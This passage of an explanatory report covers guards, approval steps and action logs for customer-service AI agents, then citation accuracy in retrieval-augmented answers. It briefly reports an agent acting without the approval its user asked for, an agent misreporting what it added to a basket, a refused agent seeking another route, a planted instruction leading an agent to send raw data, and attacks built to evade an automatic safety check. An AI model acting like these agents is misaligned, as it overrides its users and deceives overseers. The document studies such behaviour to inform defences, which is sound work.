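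Even against the read-only agent, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these cases. The harm was in the agent's reply, which might misstate a bill or ask for card details under a false pretext.

### Guiding the agent before it acts

PolicyGuard intervenes only when the agent tries to change something. Much of the work in τ²-bench's telecoms tasks comes before that, as the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do on her phone and check the result before moving on. The agent may never make a change that a guard could check.

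PolicyGuide turns the company policy into a flowchart in advance. Before the agent answers each message from the customer, a second model finds the first unfinished step in each open request and tells the agent what to do next. With GPT 5.4 in both roles, pass^4 was:

| | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Shop | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecoms | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

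The average across the three rose from 0.42 to 0.62, mostly because of the telecoms tasks. PolicyGuide also helped the airline agent complete permitted changes, which PolicyGuard had not done for GPT 5.4. The agent completed 9 of the 26 change tasks in all four attempts, up from 5. PolicyGuide did slightly worse than PolicyGuard on refusals, with 22 out of 24 compared with 24. The difference for the shop could be chance.

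The flowchart was much less effective without the second model, with pass^4 falling from 0.575 to 0.350 on a subset of 40 shop tasks. The agent apparently needed something external to track which step came next.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether agents had followed the telecoms procedure in the right order, which the benchmark's scoring does not measure. In 160 attempts, the agent reached the correct outcome by the correct procedure 17.5% of the time without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. When the unguarded agent reached the correct outcome, it had followed the whole procedure only about a third of the time.

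PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. A refund limit therefore still needs a gateway to enforce it strictly. PolicyGuide's guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation, far more than PolicyGuard's check.

### Training a model as a guard

A company may have rules that nobody has turned into code. Shang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether an agent's proposed tool calls follow the written policy. This guard let a violation through in 8.2% of conversations designed to cause one, compared with 14.8% for their agent with the policy in its prompt. It wrongly blocked something in 7.5% of legitimate conversations, slightly less often than the agent refused legitimate requests.

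Training made the guard stricter in both hostile and legitimate conversations. Before training, it let through violations in 19.6% of hostile conversations and wrongly blocked something in 3.6% of legitimate ones. If nearly all the retailer's customers are honest, the extra wrongful blocks could outnumber the violations prevented, although one serious violation might do more harm than many delayed refunds.

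The longer a task is, the more likely a guard is to wrongly block at least one call. If a guard blocks 2% of legitimate calls, independently each time, it has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of interrupting a 15-call task. Shang and colleagues tested their guard on another benchmark, VIOLA, whose recorded tasks average about 15 calls. The guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 tasks that had followed the rules. Eighteen tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that a guard should be tested on whole tasks as well as single calls.

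Shang and colleagues did not measure task completion. A request that passes the guard can still end in the wrong refund.

### Following the rules without finishing the task

The experiments with PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide used GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which performed best without a guard, gained least from PolicyGuard and lost most with ToolGuard. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for a guard to catch and more correct calls that the guard could wrongly block. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a company that changes its agent's model should retest whether the guard helps.

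*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, without adding a guard. The benchmark, developed at Salesforce, has 555 tasks in areas such as retail, payments and customer support. Software checks whether the agent took the required actions with the right arguments and in the right order, whether it did anything forbidden and whether the final records are correct. A model checks what the agent told the customer. The agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's requirements.

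One failed run shows why the evaluation uses so many checks. The agent took the right steps in the right order and gave a satisfactory reply, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake, because they showed the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

For 165 of the tasks, the requirements include at least one prohibition, such as not touching another customer's record. Sixteen systems attempted each of these tasks, giving 2,640 trials. The systems broke none of the tested prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. In 644 trials, the agent broke no tested prohibition but failed to meet another requirement.

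Enforcing the prohibitions alone could have raised the success rate from 66.8% to at most 75.6%. That maximum assumes a guard would have turned all 232 trials in which the agents broke a prohibition into complete successes. To improve further, the agents would have to get better at the permitted work, perhaps with guidance like PolicyGuide's.

The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed an average of 85.5% of the 555 tasks over three rounds, but only 78.2% in all three. A company that handles thousands of requests would therefore have many failures that a list of forbidden actions wouldn't catch.

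### Simulated and real customers

Researchers can use simulated customers to repeat the same task with different guards, and can make those customers dishonest. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, persuasive customers lied about their eligibility to try to get forbidden changes to their airline bookings. The customers succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

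Real customers may behave in ways that these simulations leave out. A customer might give up when the agent asks her to confirm the same refund again, or give an answer that could mean yes or no. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, a model also replaced the screen on which customers confirm a change, and Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The experiments measure how much longer conversations become with a guard, but not how many customers would abandon them.

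## Asking a person to approve an action

Some actions comply with a company's written rules but still need a person's decision. One example, from OpenAI's guide, is an invoice agent paying to renew a subscription. The payment may be within the agent's limits, but it commits the company to a new contract that nobody has authorised.

OpenAI recommends confining the agent to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, while routine invoices go ahead. The gateway must then distinguish these two kinds of payment. Letting the agent pay only invoices that match a purchase order, and sending every other payment to a person, is safer than listing forbidden purchases. Such a list would probably leave out subscription renewals, because few people would think of them in advance. The software must also hold the call until the person answers. Summer Yue told her email agent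 to wait for her, but the instruction was only text in a prompt, and the agent went ahead without her.

### Setting up an approval step

A company has to decide which calls need approval, who can give it, how long it lasts and what happens after a refusal. OpenAI suggests approval for changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. Microsoft adds deletions, exports and changes to permissions. For the retailer, the settings might be:

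| Proposed action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund under $200 to the original card | The gateway alone | Small and routine |
| Refund of $200 to $499 | A shift supervisor | Amount |
| Refund to a different card | A shift supervisor | Recipient |
| Deleting a customer's account | The customer-records manager | Hard to reverse |
| Exporting customer records | The privacy officer | Sensitive data |
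| Refund of $500 or more | Nobody, because the gateway refuses it | Company policy |

The $200 threshold should apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could avoid review by splitting a refund.

Microsoft's advice to name an owner for each agent also applies to responsibility for approvals. The approver needs authority over the particular decision. For example, a clerk who can approve invoices may not be authorized to renew a contract.

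An approval should cover only what the person reviewed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the exact tool, item and recipient, and checks again if any of these change. OpenAI advises reassessing the task after an approved exception. Requests for approval should also expire. If a supervisor doesn't answer a refund request by the end of her shift, the software should treat it as refused, because the customer may have received the refund another way by the next morning.

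A refused agent may look for another route, so the company also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode of its coding agent that replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that limits stay in place when an agent changes its plan. If a supervisor refuses a refund to a new card, the agent shouldn't be able to send the same money as store credit.

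People often want to correct an action instead of refusing it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 124 participants could approve each step, comment on it or specify a different action, and they specified an action 445 times. A supervisor could likewise correct the order number on a refund and then approve it.

### What the approver needs to see

OpenAI advises showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and warns against showing only the name of a familiar service. The approver also needs the grounds for the action. Consider the agent that is about to refund the kettle when the customer complained about her grinder. A prompt that asks only "Allow the refund tool?" gives the supervisor no way to notice. A fuller one would:

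| Information | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay the customer $120 |
| Record | Her order for one kettle |
| Destination | The card she paid with |
| Grounds | Her message, "My coffee grinder arrived broken", and the rule on damaged goods |

The grounds given for an action should include the customer's own words, because an agent that has confused two orders may repeat the mistake in its summary. The approval prompt should quote the rule as well as link to it, since people rarely open cited sources.

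When coding agents ask for approval, they often show the command they want to run but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. In one prompt, the agent asked permission to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it let the agent run whatever code the script contained.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the reviewer's information matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by knowing what went into the file.

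The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
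| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the restriction. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

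Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

### How often people catch a bad action

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure how well people review, researchers need to know which actions were unsafe.

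Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

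Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Its data on real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These data are harder to interpret than the test results because users may have chosen different modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

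People without a software background did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The assistant attempted 11 necessary actions and 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far. While 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% approved a public post about the user's trip. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, since a user might welcome the call even though she hadn't asked for it.

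Reviewers caught 13.6% of bad actions in Anthropic's test, about 60% in Yan's and between 45% and 76% in Hossain and colleagues'. The rates probably differ partly because Anthropic's testers saw only one bad action in a whole session, while participants in the other studies saw several within a few minutes. The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad action, so they can't establish the cause. But Anthropic's low figure is more worrying because a working refund agent should also propose few bad actions.

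People may do worse still if nothing prompts them to check. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The researchers concluded that warnings should interrupt the user's work and be quick to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident.

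Supervision has helped in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, and they paid less attention to parts of the page the agent wasn't using.

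### Previewing a plan

A person can approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of approving actions one by one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

He and colleagues tested plan previews with 248 people and six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. They divided participants into four groups, based on whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they supervised each step as the agent carried it out. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

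Participants mostly trusted the flawed plans. Only 3% to 27%, depending on the task and group, correctly judged whether such a plan would work. Editing helped a little with the currency task, where the plan had put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing also damaged good plans. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% with editing.

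An agent can also fail while carrying out a sound plan. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the steps raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. The experiments by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so these success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. People may still find it hard to judge a plausible plan, because the difficulty depends on the reader as well as the model.

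Lists of steps that an agent has already taken have a similar weakness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The last study added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the checklist, participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, but participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The samples are small, but a company shouldn't assume that a clearer display makes approvals more accurate just because approvers feel surer.

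### When approval becomes a habit

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In the test with 1,053 people, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, although testers who got through that many prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

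Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips them or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. In 80 of the reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Narrow rules can help, and only 6% of Progent's rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. A second group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the participants chose "ask" for 114 of the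 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task.

Overall, 60% of those actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people had to approve everything. In 24 of 56 cases, some participants approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, even if it felt cautious. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked two unnecessary actions without stopping any necessary work, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The retailer should have its gateway refuse whatever it never wants the agent to do, so that a hurried supervisor can't approve it.

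Another approach is to review routine cases automatically. In Yan's third group, a model allowed eight actions itself and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users still approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Automatic review protects more when it can block an action by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a monitor that traces where data came from. The monitor cut the number of attacked runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs with the monitor.

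This monitor depends on complete records of the agent's earlier steps. When the researchers removed some of those records and blocked every uncertain case, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a note of what is missing. Anthropic's automatic check uses a model and missed 7% of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that users review important changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI advises against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent an action that must never happen automatically.

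If an action is reversible, the company can make it easier to undo instead of asking a person to approve it each time. Yan proposes giving the user a short countdown to cancel an action and the option to undo it afterwards. The retailer could hold small refunds for an hour before paying them. Microsoft advises rehearsing how to reverse common failures, such as an agent creating tickets in bulk by mistake. None of this helps if the agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, because nobody can reliably recall them.

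A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, as well as planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If approvers approve these, the agent is in practice more autonomous than company policy states. The retailer could plant a few refunds for the wrong item each month and count how many its supervisors catch.

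### What an action log must record

An action log lets staff investigate mistakes that nobody caught in time. OpenAI and Microsoft list largely the same contents, which for the grinder refund might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who made the request and which agent acted | A customer, through the returns agent |
| The role and permissions in use | Refund role, for this order only |
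| The tool call and its destination | Refund $120 to the original card |
| Decisions by the gateway and any approver | Allowed under the $200 rule, with no approval needed |
| The result | The payment system's confirmation that it paid $120 |
| Times and a shared reference number | One number that links the chat, the call and the payment |

If a person approved the action, the log should also record what the screen showed her. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether she ignored a warning or was never shown one.

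The agent's own messages are a poor substitute for these records because the model may describe its actions incorrectly. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, an agent ordering food for a participant wrote that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket on the website held only two. Microsoft warns that a log of the model's responses alone looks like an audit trail but is useless to investigators. It lacks the tool calls, the permissions behind them and the decisions of the systems that received them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor takes its records from the software that runs the calls, not from the agent's description.

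The log should include blocked calls too, so investigators can tell failed attempts from completed actions. OpenAI recommends removing or shortening sensitive content, since a log that copies every customer's messages creates another store of private data to protect. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their coding agents did. The study suggests that teams should review these actions alongside the code the agents produce, and that managers should count supervision as part of the work and allow time for it.

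## How an agent attaches citations to an answer

When the retailer's agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to return her broken grinder, it can add a link to the returns page. Producing that link takes five steps. The software splits the company's documents into passages and searches for the ones that best match her question. The model writes an answer from those passages. Then either the model or other software connects the claims in the answer to particular passages, and the chat window shows the connections as links or quotations. An error at any step can leave her with a link that doesn't help.

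### From documents to an answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores both answers and their citations. The researchers split their documents into 100-word passages, partly because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. But splitting can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage gives the 90-day returns period and the next excludes refurbished goods, the search may find only the first. The agent would then give the wrong answer about a refurbished grinder, with a citation that appears to support it.

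To find passages, the software can compare the words in the question with those in each passage. It can also compare numerical representations of their meaning, so that "broken" matches "damaged". Both methods can miss the passage that contains the answer. On one of ALCE's question sets, the top five passages covered only 56.8% of the answers. Newer methods do better, but they still miss more passages when the evidence is scattered. The method in *HyperProve* (2026) found 96% and 98% of the needed passages in its top ten on two question sets, but 82% on MuSiQue, where each question needs facts from two to four passages.

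A search can also find an outdated document. Last year's returns policy matches a question about returns as well as this year's does. If the old policy allowed only 60 days, the agent may answer "60 days" and cite the passage that gives that limit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, point out that an answer with proper citations is still wrong if the cited document is wrong. The best remedy is to remove the old policy from the agent's knowledge sources.

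The model then receives the question and the passages, usually with instructions for using them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer. The small model tested in the paper, with 7 billion parameters, abstained on 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the question set. A model that doesn't abstain when the right passage is missing may answer from its training and cite whichever passage looks closest.

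Even with the right passage, the model may claim more than the passage supports. Suppose the returns page says the retailer issues refunds within five working days of receiving an item. If the agent tells the customer her money will arrive within five days, it has left out the time the parcel and her bank will take.

### Three ways to link claims to passages

The simplest method is to have the model write a mark, such as a passage number, after each claim. When Gao and colleagues gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT five passages per question, the citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences on one question set and 51.1% on a harder one. The model generates the mark the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so it can write the wrong number and send the customer to an unrelated page.

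Alternatively, software can search for support after the model has written its answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 18% of methods using outside evidence work this way, while 58% retrieve the evidence first. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages, then used software to attach the best match to each sentence. The answers were nearly as accurate as when ChatGPT was given passages, but the share of fully supported sentences fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Many correct sentences didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough to match.

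Linking citations after the answer is written works better when it includes more thorough searching. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It measured coverage, the share of the citations in a reference answer that the system also gave. On ALCE, an advanced method that linked afterwards reached 75% coverage, compared with 37% for one that cited while writing. On a fact-checking benchmark, linking afterwards again had higher coverage, at 74% against 27%, but citing while writing had the higher score for citation correctness, at 94% against 75%. The method that linked afterwards also searched repeatedly and verified its citations, so the methods differed in more than timing. Search quality mattered under both approaches. Adding retrieval to a model that cited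 while writing raised its correctness score on the fact-checking benchmark from 27% to 77%.

A model provider can also build citations into the interface that developers use to call the model. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for one such feature, describes how it works:

1. The developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on.
2. Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers who want longer or shorter units can supply their own.
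3. As the model answers, it points to one or more consecutive sentences for each claim it cites.
4. The software converts each pointer into a record containing the exact text and its location in the document.

For the customer with the grinder, one record might contain:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | You have 90 days to return it |
| Cited text | "Customers may return damaged goods within 90 days of the order date." |
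| Document | Returns policy |
| Location | Characters 412 to 480 |

The software copies the cited text from the document, so the quotation can't include words the model made up. Anthropic guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to a document the developer supplied. But the model still chooses which sentence to cite, and that sentence may not support the claim. In Anthropic's own testing, the feature produced citations with higher recall and precision than asking for them in the prompt.

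The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. If a developer asks for the answer only as structured data, the response may contain few citations or none. The model can read a document's title and any background notes the developer attaches, but it can't cite them. If the date of a returns policy appears only in those notes, the quotation won't show the customer how old the policy is.

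The retailer also decides how much of this information to display. The chat window can use exact locations to show the cited sentence or highlight it on the page. If the window links only to the top of a long returns policy, the customer has to find the sentence herself.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, scores citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims, usually single sentences, that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claims they are attached to.

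Suppose the agent answers the customer in four sentences with five citations:

| Claim | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return damaged goods for 90 days after ordering. | A: "Customers may return damaged goods during the returns period." B: "The returns period is 90 days from the order date." | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| Return postage on your grinder is free. | C: "We pay return postage on all damaged goods." | Yes | 1 of 1 |
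| We will refund the card you paid with. | D: "We pay all refunds to the original card." | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The money will reach you within five days. | E: "We issue refunds within five working days of receiving an item." | No | 0 of 1 |

The citations fully support three of the four claims, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations help support a claim, so precision is 80%.

ALCE's exact rules matter when a claim has several citations. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a claim *s*:

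- The claim counts towards recall if *C* is not empty and the passages in *C*, read together, fully support *s*.
- A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support *s* alone and the other passages in *C* fully support *s* without it.
- A citation counts towards precision if *C* fully supports *s* and the citation is not irrelevant.

Passage A can't support the first claim alone because it doesn't give the length of the returns period. But B can't support the claim without A, so A is not irrelevant. If the agent also cited the delivery charges page for the postage claim, that citation would be irrelevant because C would still support the claim without it. Precision would then fall to 4/6, while recall would stay at 3/4.

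These rules penalize partial support. If the agent cited only A for the first claim, recall would fall to 2/4. A would also stop counting towards precision, even though it supports half of the claim. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example of a sentence with two facts, where one passage supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE treats the second passage as redundant, though a reader might find it useful.

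High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. This answer would get the same scores even if the returns policy were out of date. Gao and colleagues also tried using the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage. This got almost perfect citation scores but a low score for correctness, because the copied sentences left out much of what the question asked for.

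### Automatic judges of support

Checking citations by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model to test whether a passage supports a claim. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter model trained to detect whether one text logically follows from another. It agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision.

The judge's average scores were closer to the human ones than these figures suggest. On one question set, the judge gave ChatGPT a recall of 75.3%, and people gave it 74.7%. Errors in opposite directions probably cancelled out. A judge like this can be good enough for comparing two systems but unreliable for checking individual answers.

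Suppose the retailer's agent makes 2,000 claims, and its citations fully support 1,900 of them. A judge that misclassifies 15% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones would flag 285 of the supported claims and 85 of the unsupported ones. Only 23% of the flagged claims would be unsupported. If the company blocked every answer that the judge flagged, it would mostly block well-supported answers.

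A company can also get an inflated score by using the same judge to improve its answers and to score them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the judge scored highest for recall. The judge scored the selected answers at 83.9% recall, while people scored them at 79.3%. The selection improved the answers, but by less than the judge's score implied.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 automatic judges on citations that were supportive, partly supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. All of them were poor at recognising partial support. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage says only that Ledger is in the film, a gap that a hurried human reader might also miss.

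The judges also did worse when they had to combine several sources. GPT models had particular trouble with chains of facts and with separate facts about the same thing. Further training on the benchmark's examples raised most of the language models above 90% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. These trained judges also beat existing specialised ones on a different dataset. Training can therefore prevent much of the error, but a company should still test a judge on its own documents, including cases where a passage supports only part of a claim.

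### When the evidence is in several documents

Low recall can mean that the model answered wrongly or that it answered correctly but cited too little. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates these problems with a benchmark called CiteControl. Its questions have known answers and known evidence, so the researchers don't need an automatic judge. They score citations only when the answer is correct, and the score is the share of the needed documents that the model cited.

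Each question comes with about 20 documents. In two of the four question sets, one document contains all the evidence. It states the answer outright in RepliQA, while in BoolQ-M the model has to infer a yes or no from it. MuSiQue questions need a chain of facts from several documents. NeoQA has some questions of that kind and others that require the model to work out the time between two events. The table shows the average share of the needed documents that four of the 18 models cited:

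| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

All but the smallest models cited single documents almost perfectly, even when the answer was only implied. Every model did worse when it had to draw on several documents. GPT-5.2 did best, but it now has successors, so current models may do better.

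Most models cited too few documents for these questions. They usually cited the document containing the final answer but often left out those supporting earlier steps in the reasoning. Suppose the order record shows that a customer's grinder is refurbished, and the returns page gives refurbished goods 30 days. The agent correctly answers "30 days" but cites only the returns page. The customer can check the 30-day rule but can't use the citation to confirm that it applies to her grinder.

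Seeing the answer in one document may make a model less likely to cite the others it needs. On NeoQA, most models cited more of the needed documents when they had to calculate a length of time than when they followed a chain of facts across documents. The calculated answer doesn't appear in either document, so neither stands out as the obvious source.

When Buchmann and Gurevych gave a simple search tool the question and the correct answer, it found 70.4% of the needed MuSiQue documents, more than Llama 3.1 8B but fewer than GPT-5.2. The tool made different mistakes from the models. It was relatively good at finding the start of a chain because it matched words in the question as well as the answer. For all six models they tried, citations were better on average when they combined the model's own citations with search scores and measurements of which documents the model attended to. This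 suggests that a company could run a search after the model answers to add sources it left out.

### Why a supporting citation may not be the source of the answer

A cited passage can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model had the document in its prompt, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. If a model draws on its training to state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that confirms it, the citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalisation. A method that looks for sources only after the answer is complete can't produce faithful citations, however well the sources support the answer.

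A customer checking one answer mainly needs the cited page to support it. If the current returns page says 90 days, she can rely on it even if the model didn't. Faithfulness matters more to the retailer, because an agent that says "90 days" from memory may keep saying it after the retailer shortens the period to 60. The retailer could test for this by changing the number in a copy of the page and asking again. Wallat and colleagues include a similar condition in their account of faithfulness, but their experiment tests a different one, that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change the citations.

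They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages. For example, it correctly said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two of them.
2. The researchers copied the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of another document, such as a page about a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon.
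3. The model answered the same question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. If the same words appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for them.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, like the Nixon page. The rate was 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

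The 57% figure measures how often the model cited one kind of altered document, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. It excludes the roughly one-third of cases where the original words didn't reappear in the answer. The researchers also checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to answer the question. Given only the altered document, the model produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given documents it had originally cited. So most of the altered documents probably didn't contain the claim, though the researchers had expected a rate near zero.

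Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and found much lower rates. They copied four words from the model's answer into a relevant passage that it hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

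Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document to its existing citations. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. They also kept cases where the answer changed. Neither figure is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control to measure how often the model would cite each passage without the copied words. The control made a large difference for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. By a loose count, which accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages after the change. But it had cited all of them before the change, so the copied words hadn't caused those citations.

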